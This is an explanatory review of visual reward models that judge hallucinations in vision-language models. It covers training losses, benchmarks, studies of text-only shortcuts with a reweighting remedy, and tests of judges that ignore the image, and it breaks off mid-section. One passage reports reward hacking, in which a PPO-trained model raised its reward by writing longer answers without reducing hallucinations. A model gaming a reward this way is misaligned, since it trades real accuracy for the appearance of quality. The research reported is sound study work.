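# Visual reward models for hallucination detection, and whether text-only preference data makes them more robust

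## What visual reward models are and how they judge hallucinations

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a small component called a projector converts those features into the form the language model uses for input words, and the language model writes an answer from the image and the question. These models can describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures, but they also hallucinate. A visual hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image does not support, such as a mention of a dog that is not there or of a third person where the photograph shows two. Hallucinations were very common in late 2023. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check answers to 146 prompts. They found hallucinations in 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision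 model, and in 61% of answers from LLaVA 1.5, a widely used open model.

A visual reward model, also called a multimodal reward model, is one tool for reducing hallucinations. Given an image and a question, it either scores one answer or picks the better of two. It is almost always a vision-language model that has been adapted to judge answers rather than produce them.

Visual reward models are used late in training. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of a vision-language model into three phases: pre-training on images with captions, instruction tuning on example dialogues, and alignment with human preferences. During instruction tuning the model only imitates good answers, whereas preference data also includes bad answers marked as bad. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues,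 2023) argues that imitation encourages hallucination because whoever wrote the example answers did not know what the model could make out in the picture, so the model learns to guess at details it cannot see.

### From predicting words to giving scores

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its last layer turns the model's internal state, a long vector, into one number for every token in the vocabulary. To build a discriminative reward model, developers replace that layer with one that turns the same vector into a single score. Sun and colleagues used this design in the first system to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to a vision-language model. Their reward model reads the image, the question and the complete answer, and a linear layer maps the vector at the last token to a score for the whole answer. The last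 token is the natural choice because only its vector can reflect everything that came before.

A visual reward model takes everything beneath its scoring layer from an existing vision-language model, including that model's weaknesses. Sun and colleagues found in early experiments that their reward model sometimes could not detect hallucinations, and they attributed this to a poor match between vision and language in the model it came from. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several designs for the scoring layer. A single linear layer gave the worst results, and two layers with a non-linear function between them gave the best. Adding more layers did not improve the results.

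A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and writes its judgement as text. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, give their model an image, a question, one or two answers and an instruction. The model then writes either a score or a sentence stating which answer is better, with an explanation if its training data contained explanations. They train it with the ordinary loss for predicting text, computed only on the judgement. Any vision-language model can judge answers this way without extra training, given a suitable prompt, which is why Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, tested only generative judges. Some systems combine the designs by having the model write a critique of the answer, which a scoring layer then scores.

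Discriminative models are fast, which matters when a training run needs a score for every answer it generates, but they give no reasons for their scores. Generative models give reasons but need far more computation. Zhang and colleagues trained the main designs on a common dataset and compared them on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, a test described below. The discriminative model chose correctly in 78.4% of cases, and a generative model that writes only "1" or "2" did so in 77.2%. R1-Reward, a generative model that reasons at length before choosing, scored 72.3% after imitation training and 85.7% after reinforcement learning was added. In this comparison, written reasoning improved accuracy only after reinforcement learning.

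### The Bradley-Terry loss

Discriminative reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt with a label saying which is better; the better one is the "chosen" answer and the other the "rejected" one. The label does not say how good either answer is, so the model has no target score to copy. Developers get round this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first answer beats the second:

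P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. If they were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. This raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly where the model has them in the wrong order.

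The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. The image is only an input to r, and nothing in the loss requires the model to use it. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers will lower the loss, which is one reason these models often fail on unfamiliar data.

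### Three uses of preferences

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The vision-language model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the vision-language model unchanged, but the system must write and score n answers to every question. *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024), which trained its reward model partly on text preferences, used n = 8 as the standard setting.

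Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the answering model. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable in future. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that score well without being good, so developers usually subtract a penalty. The quantity to maximise is then

r(image, question, answer) − β × KL

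where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional "value" model to predict the expected reward and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. Four models are then in play: the one in training, its frozen original, the reward model and the value model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model. It draws a group of answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

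The penalty is not always enough. When Sun and colleagues ran PPO against an ordinary visual reward model, the answering model learned to increase its reward by writing longer answers, and its score on their hallucination test did not improve.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, draws the contrast plainly: *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as using preference data to train a reward model first, whereas DPO trains the answering model on the same data directly. The trick, set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), starts from the penalised objective above. For the model that maximises it, the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the answer's probability under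 the optimised model divided by its probability under the frozen original. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and the prompt term cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

If β = 0.1 and training has raised the chosen answer's log-ratio to 5 and lowered the rejected answer's to −3, the difference in brackets is 8. Multiplying it by β gives 0.8, and the loss is 0.37, as in the earlier case. The answering model's own probabilities now replace the scores.

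DPO doesn't use a reward model during training, but its preference pairs still need labels, which a reward model can provide. Wang, Zang and colleagues use their unified reward model to rank and score a system's outputs, then keep the best and worst as a pair and run DPO on the pairs.

### Preference data with images, captions or neither

All these methods need preference pairs, which come in three kinds.

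Text-only preference data is collected without images. For example, a prompt might read "Why does bread dough rise?" One answer says that yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. The other says that the flour expands as it gets warm. The label marks the first answer as better.

Visual preference data has an image in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain a photograph of a kitchen table and the request "Describe this picture." One answer reads "A bowl of lemons stands next to a knife," and the other reads "A bowl of lemons stands next to a knife and a glass of water." The photograph shows no glass, so the label marks the first answer as better. Both answers are fluent and plausible, so you need the photograph to tell which is accurate.

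Caption-based preference data is visual preference data in which a written description replaces each image. The two answers about the table stay the same, but the prompt now contains the sentence "A wooden table with a blue bowl of four lemons and, to its right, a kitchen knife." A text-only model can compare the answers with this description and detect the extra glass. The comparison depends on the caption, so if the caption left out the knife, both answers would contain something the description does not support. For their caption-based set, Wang, Gan and colleagues used human-written captions for images from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had GPT-4o-mini write detailed captions for the rest.

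Text-only data is the most plentiful of the three. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions, drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 language models, and used GPT-4 to grade every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each set of four answers yields up to six pairs, and the dataset contains 340,025 pairs. On the visual side, the dataset released with *RLAIF-V* (2024) has about 83,000 pairs and was the largest open one Wang, Gan and colleagues knew of when they wrote. Its labels also come from a model. The method splits each answer into sentences, turns each sentence into a question about the image, and has an open vision-language model rate how trustworthy the sentence is.

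Human labels are even scarcer. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000. Yu, Yao and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about which of two long answers was better when each had its own flaws. So they had people correct the hallucinated passages instead, and used the corrected text as the chosen answer. This gave them 1,400 examples with an average of 2.65 corrections each. Wrong objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, wrong positions 20.3% and wrong numbers 16.5%.

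The shortage has eased somewhat. By 2025, Zhang and colleagues could assemble about 200,000 preference pairs from existing multimodal collections. But larger totals can be misleading because they often mix tasks. The unified dataset of Wang, Zang and colleagues has about 236,000 examples, but only 50,000 concern answers about still images. The rest concern video or the quality of generated images.

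### Testing the reward model

Researchers can test a reward model directly by giving it pairs of answers with known labels and measuring how often it ranks the better answer higher. This is called pairwise accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%.

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of this kind for hallucinations. It contains 1,250 pairs: 749 on hallucination, 318 on reasoning and 183 on general requests. Because the groups differ so much in size, results are reported in two ways. Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs judged correctly, while macro accuracy is the plain average of the three group scores. A model with 80% on hallucination, 60% on reasoning and 50% on general requests would have an overall accuracy of 70.5% and a macro accuracy of 63.3%. For anyone interested in hallucinations, the hallucination group score is more useful than either. The annotators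 also tagged errors by type in 895 pairs. Of these, 531 concern whether an object is in the picture, 184 concern misrecognised text, scenes, positions or faces, and 60 concern counting.

The pairs are hard by design. Li and colleagues ran four small vision-language models over a large pool of general and hallucination pairs and kept only those that all four consistently got wrong. People then removed pairs with faulty or ambiguous labels. Scores can therefore fall far below 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, as expected for one of the four filtering models, but Phi-3.5-Vision, which was not used for filtering, scored only 22.4%. On pairs drawn at random with the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench thus measures performance on cases that mislead small models and is a poor guide to how often a judge errs on ordinary ones.

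Multimodal RewardBench is broader, with 5,211 pairs in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. Yasunaga and colleagues hired expert annotators for the long answers and told them to look for major errors and omissions, including errors in recognising what the image shows. The benchmark has no separate category for hallucination. Visual errors fall under general correctness, along with factual and reasoning errors, and under visual question answering, where the answers are a few words long. A reward model could therefore improve its total score by getting better at judging code or social bias, without getting better at detecting hallucinations.

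MM-RLHF-RewardBench reports ordinary pairwise accuracy and a stricter figure, Acc+, which counts a sample as correct only when the model ranks all of its pairs correctly. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks, but most of the tasks involve generating or editing images, so it is less relevant to hallucinations in written answers.

### Testing the answers

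The other approach is to use the reward model for best-of-n sampling or training, then count hallucinations in the resulting answers. Most such counts derive from CHAIR, a measure introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), which compares the objects named in a caption with those known to be in the image. Its two versions measure the share of object mentions that are hallucinated and the share of sentences that contain a hallucinated object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still reports both, but computes the second over whole captions.

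Object HalBench applies this idea to detailed descriptions of COCO photographs. Yu, Yao and colleagues use eight differently worded prompts to make the results more stable, and report two rates. The response-level rate, which is what "hallucination rate" usually means, is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object. The mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that are wrong. Neither rate counts errors in colour or position.

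*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) annotates 1,004 images with the objects visible in them and with absent objects that a model might well hallucinate. The model under test receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns from its description and keeps those on AMBER's list of objects, so no language model acts as judge. Suppose an image has ten annotated visible objects, and the description names four of them plus one object that is absent. AMBER's version of CHAIR, the share of named objects that are absent, is then 1 in 5, or 20%. Cover, the share of visible objects that the description names, is 4 in 10, or 40%. Hal is 1 because the description contains at least one hallucination, and the average of Hal over all images is the hallucination rate. If the annotators had listed the absent object as a likely hallucination, a further measure called Cog is also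 20%. A separate part of AMBER uses yes/no questions to test existence, attributes and relations between objects.

Hal should be read alongside Cover, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by saying less. In the original results, GPT-4V got 4.6% of its object mentions wrong and Qwen-VL got 5.5% wrong, yet GPT-4V had the higher hallucination rate, at 30.7% against 23.6%. GPT-4V also covered 67.1% of the real objects, compared with 49.4% for Qwen-VL, and a model that mentions more has more chances to make a mistake.

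MMHal-Bench, made by Sun and colleagues, uses 96 open-ended questions instead of descriptions. The questions fall into eight types, such as counting, spatial relations and questions about objects that do not exist. The judge is GPT-4, which does not see the image. It compares each answer with a list of the objects in the image and an answer written by a person, and this comparison produces a score and a hallucination rate. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human judgement in 94% of cases for two models. Yu, Yao and colleagues found it unreliable because the written annotations leave out much of what is in the pictures, so the judge cannot check claims about the rest. They had people count hallucinations instead. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well. With only 96 questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten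 percentage points either way, so differences of two or three points deserve little weight.

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy on pairs predicts how much it improves a model's answers. They had six judges each pick the best of eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with images. Judges with higher accuracy on VL-RewardBench produced larger gains, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91 for the two answering models. With GPT-4o as judge, one answering model went from 35.7% to 52.5% correct. But six judges is a small sample, and some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs also came from MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro mostly tests knowledge and reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether a judge that does well on hallucination pairs also lowers the hallucination rate.

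## The view that these models fail because they learn shortcuts in the text

The Bradley-Terry loss does not require a reward model to use the image, so a model can reach a low loss from the wording of the answers alone if that wording reveals the labels. Such a pattern in the wording is a text-only shortcut. It predicts the labels in one set of visual preference data but fails on data collected differently. Text-only shortcuts are distinct from text-only preference data, which other groups propose adding as a remedy.

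*The Devil Is in the Details* (Zichao Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that such shortcuts cause the failures. (A different Li led the work on VL-RewardBench.) The paper studies reward models under distribution shift, where the data a model has to judge differs from the data it learned from.

### Three datasets and three reward models

Li and colleagues built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters. They added a linear scoring layer and froze the vision encoder. They then trained the projector, the language model and the scoring layer for one pass through the data.

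Each model learned from only one dataset. VLFeedback supplied 79,258 training instructions with four answers each, and its preference labels come from GPT-4V. POVID supplied 16,336 instructions with two answers each. Its makers inserted hallucinations into correct answers to produce the rejected ones. RLHF-V, the set of human corrections described earlier, supplied 5,265 instructions. For testing, the researchers held back 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the others, and made sure no image appeared in both the training and test data.

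The three datasets cover similar tasks, mainly describing images and answering questions about them, and in all three the better answer is supposed to be the more faithful and helpful one. A model that had learned to check answers against images should therefore do reasonably well on all three. The pairwise accuracies were as follows.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
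|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on test data from their own datasets and 68.1% in the six cases where the test data came from a different dataset. The model trained on POVID had the widest gap. It ranked every POVID test pair correctly but scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, a score indistinguishable from guessing on a test of 400 pairs.

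Accuracy did not always fall on unfamiliar data. The model trained on VLFeedback was slightly more accurate on POVID than on its own test set. POVID's pairs are evidently easy for a model trained on other data to rank, but training on them teaches a model little that applies to other datasets.

### Deleting the images

To find out how much of the accuracy on familiar data depended on the images, Li and colleagues trained the same models again without them, so the models read only the question and the answer. Each was tested without images on the dataset it was trained on. They scored 85.4% on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V, an average of only 1.2 points below the models that had images in both training and testing. POVID's rejected answers are wrong because they contain hallucinations, and the model trained on POVID identified them almost every time without seeing the images.

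A second test used the ordinary reward models, which had been trained with images. When the researchers removed the images only at test time, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points, so training with images had not made these models depend on them much.

High accuracy without images can reflect good judgment, because some answers are worse for reasons visible in the text, such as ignoring the question or contradicting themselves. But the image-removed models did well on their own datasets and poorly on the others, which suggests that they learned shortcuts. A general sense of what makes a good answer would have transferred better.

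POVID shows how a shortcut can get into the data. Suppose the question is "What colour is the bus?" and the correct answer is "The bus is red." To make a rejected answer, a language model adds a hallucination: "The bus is red, and a man with a suitcase is waiting beside it." The man is not in the picture, so the label is right. But the added clause is also irrelevant to the question, and if many rejected answers contain irrelevant description, a reward model can learn to mark it down whether or not it is true. Li and colleagues found this pattern in real POVID pairs. When they slightly altered the two answers in one pair as a stress test, neither the ordinary model nor the image-removed model scored the better answer higher. This single constructed case illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

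They give two reasons why a model would learn such patterns even when given the image. First, preference datasets contain plenty of them, many too subtle for people to notice. Second, text is easier to learn from, because an answer is short and most of its words matter, while little of the fine detail in an image bears on the label. A model trained only to lower its average loss tends to learn the easier feature first.

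### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

The image-removal tests show that shortcuts are enough to do well on familiar data, but not that they cause the errors on unfamiliar data. To test whether they do, Li and colleagues devised a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD).

The calculation uses two reward models that start from the same weights and learn from the same pairs, one with images and one without. The researchers run the image-removed model on test pairs from a different dataset and sort the pairs by the result. Pairs that it ranks correctly go into a "shortcut-success" subset, and pairs that it ranks wrongly go into a "shortcut-fail" subset. They then measure the accuracy of the ordinary model, which sees the images, on each subset:

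SFD = accuracy on the shortcut-success subset − accuracy on the shortcut-fail subset

In a hypothetical test of 400 pairs, the image-removed model ranks 240 correctly and 160 wrongly. The ordinary model gets 204 of the 240 right (85%) and 72 of the 160 (45%). SFD is the difference, 40 points. The ordinary model does worse than chance on the pairs where the text misleads, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 69%.

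The SFD in this invented case is close to the real mean of 39.5 points. Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points. So the ordinary models tended to fail on the same pairs as models without images, even though they had the images.

Shortcuts may not account for all of that gap. If a test pair has the wrong label, both models will probably rank it sensibly and be marked wrong. If an answer is worse for a reason that is plain from the text, both will probably get it right. Two models with the same starting weights and training pairs would also agree to some extent anyway. Repeating the calculation with two ordinary models that both see the images would show how large a gap to expect when the inputs are the same. Without that baseline, 39.5 points is better read as an upper limit on the effect of shortcuts than as an estimate.

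### Other explanations for the failure

The VLFeedback model transferred best, but VLFeedback is also by far the largest of the three datasets, so its size could explain the result. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000, the model's average on the two unfamiliar datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. The POVID model averaged 53.9% with 16,000 instructions, and the RLHF-V model averaged 71.3% with 5,000. At these sizes, the content of the data mattered far more than the amount.

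Length is another possible shortcut, since reward models for text are known to favour longer answers. The chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Always choosing the shorter answer would therefore get at most 68.5% of POVID's training pairs right, whereas the image-removed model reached 99.5% on POVID's test set. The researchers also built test sets in which chosen and rejected answers were equally long overall, and the image-removed models were only slightly less accurate on them.

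Length could be part of the explanation, but not all of it. Longer answers tend to be worse in POVID and better in RLHF-V, so a preference for short answers learned from POVID would lower accuracy on RLHF-V. This combination of training and test data had the lowest accuracy. However, the VLFeedback model did very well on POVID, even though longer answers tend to be better in its own training data.

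Another possible explanation is that the models received too little visual detail. InternVL2 cuts each picture into patches and encodes them separately, and the main experiments allowed up to six patches per picture. Raising this limit generally improved accuracy modestly on unfamiliar data, except for the VLFeedback model, and did not change accuracy on familiar data. SFD barely fell when the limit rose from six patches to twelve. The 8-billion-parameter version did better than the versions with 2 and 4 billion, but at every size, the model trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V.

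### Giving more weight to pairs that the text does not settle

Li and colleagues leave the data as it is and change how much each pair counts. They consider it impractical to clean the shortcuts out of the data, because many of the patterns are invisible to the people who would have to remove them.

They train two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. For each pair, they compute the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss of both models, L_image for the model with images and L_text for the image-removed one. The pair's weight in training the model with images is

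weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text)

Suppose the image-removed model has a loss of 0.1 on some pair, meaning it gives the correct ranking a probability of about 90%, and the model with images has a loss of 0.3. The weight is 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.25. On another pair, the model with images has the same loss, but the image-removed model has a loss of 1.2, meaning it favours the wrong answer. The weight is 1.2 / (0.3 + 1.2), or 0.8. The two pairs would normally count equally because the model with images has the same loss on both. The weighting gives the second pair, which the image-removed model gets wrong, 3.2 times the influence of the first. The image-removed model is used only during training, so scoring an answer takes no more computation than before.

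A theoretical argument also supports the formula. It assumes that both models have learned everything their inputs allow, so that each loss approximates the remaining uncertainty about the label. If the image removes a fraction ρ of the uncertainty that remains after reading the text, the weight is approximately 1 / (2 − ρ). This is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it removes all the remaining uncertainty. The weight of 0.25 in the first example lies outside this range because the model with the image does worse there than the one without. That can easily happen for a single pair during training, so real training only approximates the case the argument describes.

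Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. The smaller models also gained, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion, and the reweighted models picked better answers in best-of-64 sampling. SFD fell in all six combinations, but this is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy, because SFD measures how closely a model agrees with one that has no images, and the method trains the model to differ from it.

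The gain in accuracy is the best evidence for the shortcut view, because changing only the weight given to particular pairs closed almost half of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. An average gap of nearly 12 points remained, which may be due to shortcuts that reweighting did not remove or to something else.

### Where the argument is weakest

The remedy gives less weight to whatever an image-removed model can learn, but some of that is legitimate. Take a rejected answer that reads "There are two cups on the table, so the table holds three cups." The answer contradicts itself, so the error is clear without the picture. If the image-removed model has a loss of 0.05 on this pair and the model with images still gets it wrong, with a loss of 1.0, the weight is about 0.05. The model with images then learns almost nothing from a pair it should learn from. This may partly explain the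 drop of 1.2 points on familiar data, or the drop may come only from losing shortcuts that used to work there.

Older work on image classifiers used the same basic idea and ran into a related problem. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains one classifier to be biased and trains another with more weight on the samples that are difficult for the first. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) showed that this works poorly when the biased classifier is not biased enough. If it also learns some of the correct feature, the most useful samples become easy for it and receive too little weight. An image-removed reward model is safer in this respect because it cannot learn from images it never receives. However, it learns both good and bad textual cues, and the formula cannot distinguish between them.

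The evidence is also narrow, covering only three datasets and three sizes of one model family. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check with Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model from another family. When they trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs from the MM-RLHF dataset, it scored 94.7% on the same project's benchmark and 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. These scores are not directly comparable because VL-RewardBench is designed to be hard. But a model trained on 50,000 of their own pairs scored 77.1% and 75.9% on the same benchmarks, so much of the difference comes from the training data.

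They give a similar diagnosis. In many datasets, they argue, the chosen answers come mostly from stronger models and the rejected ones from weaker models, so a reward model can learn to recognise a writing style. They also argue that pairs made by inserting errors teach it to recognise edits. They therefore draw the answers to each question from a single model, so that good and bad answers share a style. Adding five public datasets, including VLFeedback and POVID, to their initial data without cleaning lowered overall accuracy across three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%. Adding the same sources after cleaning raised it to 80.5%. This fits the shortcut view but doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts, because the cleaning also corrected faulty labels and GPT-5.2 had graded the new answers using a reference answer.

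A pattern in the test can also inflate a score. Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation of R1-Reward, the reasoning reward model mentioned earlier, always showed the better answer first. In their own evaluation, R1-Reward scored 57.5% on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, which casts doubt on the 85.7% reported above.

### Removing or swapping the image that a judge sees

Several groups have since run image-removal tests on vision-language models acting as judges. Most of these are general-purpose models prompted to judge, without special training on preference pairs. The tests therefore help assess whether visual judges in general rely on the text, but they cannot show that a particular preference dataset taught a judge to do so.

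*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results closest to those of Li and colleagues. Six models chose between two answers, with and without the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a collection of human preferences between answers about pictures, removing the image never lowered accuracy by more than 2.9 points, and two models did slightly better without it. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 4.0 points, such as from 61.1% to 57.9% for GPT-4o.

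The judges instead relied mostly on informativeness, meaning how much explanation, context and detail an answer adds to a minimal reply. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. As a judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of cases where people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of cases where they preferred the other. Length accounts for part of this gap, which shrank from 59.0 points to 44.6 when the researchers kept only pairs of similar length.

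A preference for more informative answers is a particular problem for hallucination detection, because a hallucinated detail makes an answer more informative. It also complicates the shortcut view, since these judges followed the text too, even though the experiment did not train them on POVID or VLFeedback. Some of the tendency may therefore come from the underlying vision-language model, in which case better preference data would not remove all of it. The judges often answered the question correctly when asked it directly, but then chose the wrong answer when judging. Prompting GPT-4o to correct both answers against the picture, and then compare the originals with the corrected version, raised its accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.5% to 75.8% without additional training.

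A small drop in accuracy can be due to the test as much as to the judge. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs, so a judge that always picked the more informative one would do well. The image made more difference on that 32% than on the rest. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports something similar for POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Removing three quarters of the image tokens, the units in which the language model receives the picture, lowered accuracy by only about 3%. However, the tokens were removed at random, so the remaining quarter still came from all over the picture, and the models may have seen enough to answer.

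Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, wrote new questions that cannot be answered properly without the image and had 26 models score single answers from 1 to 10. They then replaced the image with a black one or an unrelated picture and measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall. A drop from 9 to 5, for example, is 4 of a possible 8 points, or 0.5. A careful judge should come close to 1, because an answer about a bus deserves a low score when the picture shows a kitchen.

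The average score was 0.287 for black images and 0.516 for unrelated ones, but scores varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.912 and 0.955, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.049 and 0.160. General ability does not explain the difference well, since GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, scored only 0.192 and 0.296. The test also included models trained as judges, which are the most similar to reward models, but this training had not reliably taught them to check the picture. LLaVA-Critic-7B scored 0.238 and 0.452, and its 72-billion-parameter version scored lower, at 0.147 and 0.250.

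Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both studies, with quite different results. Zou and colleagues found that it lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points of accuracy without the image. Lee and colleagues found that it lowered its scores by 0.423 of the possible amount when given a black image and by 0.760 when given an unrelated one. The two findings are compatible because a judge's scores can change a great deal without affecting its ranking. For example, a judge that takes three points off both answers when the image is removed still ranks them the same way. Best-of-n sampling and preference pairs depend on the ranking, so the accuracy test is more relevant to those uses. Lee and colleagues tested only single scores, which they name as a limitation.

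Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, provide the clearest evidence that these judges get some information from the image. They had 11 judges accept or reject single answers, some correct and some not, under four conditions, with and without an explanation attached to the answer. They measured discriminability, which is how well a judge separates correct from incorrect answers regardless of how lenient it is. Replacing the image with a blank one reduced discriminability in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition.

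The text still had a strong effect. When a plausible explanation was attached, 14 judges rejected an average of 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%. The rate fell by 20.9 points on questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. But the judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, and their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change, so the main effect was to make them more lenient. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was present. For a reward model that compares two answers, a uniform shift towards leniency would cancel out, but a persuasive explanation could still mislead it if only the worse answer had one.

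A judge whose verdict changes with the image can still be judging badly. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) added irrelevant images to text-only tasks, told the judges to ignore them, and found that the images made the judges' labels less stable. The effect may depend on the task, because Lee and colleagues found in a similar test that scores moved by only about a tenth of the possible amount on average.

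In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed the answer rather than the image. They took a correct answer and altered one visual claim, such as a colour or a number. When they also spoiled the reasoning, ordinary judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time. When they kept the reasoning fluent and plausible, accuracy was over ten points lower, as we would expect if the judges depend on clues in the text.

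They then asked each judge directly about the visual detail in question, which separates errors of perception from errors of judgement. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked 30.5% of the pairs wrongly. In 14.0% of all pairs it had also misread the picture, and in 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still preferred the false answer. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained as a judge, ranked 23.5% wrongly, with 9.4% involving a misread picture and 14.1% a correct answer to the direct question. Over-reliance on the text could account for the errors where the judge answered the direct question correctly, which were the majority for both models. In the rest, the judge had misread the picture, and removing shortcuts from the preference data would not by itself correct that.

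## The view that preferences learned from text carry over to images

In most of the errors that Park and colleagues examined, the judge had interpreted the image correctly but still preferred the false answer. Better judgement might correct such errors where better vision would not, and a model can learn to judge from text. Wang, Gan and colleagues based *RoVRM* (Robust Visual Reward Model; preprint 2024, AAAI conference 2025) on this idea. They argue that text captures human preferences well and that a model can transfer preferences learned from text to other kinds of input. If so, plentiful text-only preference data can make up for scarce visual preference data.

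Meta described a similar method a month before Wang and colleagues, who believed they were the first to combine preferences from different modalities, such as text and images. The visual reward model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) takes its main language layers from a reward model for text. Meta's researchers froze those layers and trained the vision encoder and the layers that bring in image information. Freezing the language layers generally gave better accuracy than training them further, especially on tasks that depend on knowledge or language quality. This suggests that judgement learned from text is useful for answers about images. But both versions started from the text reward model, so the comparison does not show how much the text preferences contributed or whether they helped with hallucinations.

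### Why text preferences might transfer

A visual reward model uses the same language model and scoring layer whether or not the prompt contains an image, so training on text-only preference pairs changes most of the model that later scores answers about images.

The standards for a good text answer and a good image description also overlap. UltraFeedback, the text-only dataset used for RoVRM, grades answers partly on truthfulness and honesty. Cui and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it agrees with the instructions and real-world knowledge and does not contradict itself. Honesty includes expressing uncertainty when the model does not know something. A description of a photograph should meet the same standards. A reward model that has learned to mark down a history answer for an invented date might also mark down a description for mentioning a dog that is not in the photograph, but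 only if it can tell from the photograph that there is no dog.

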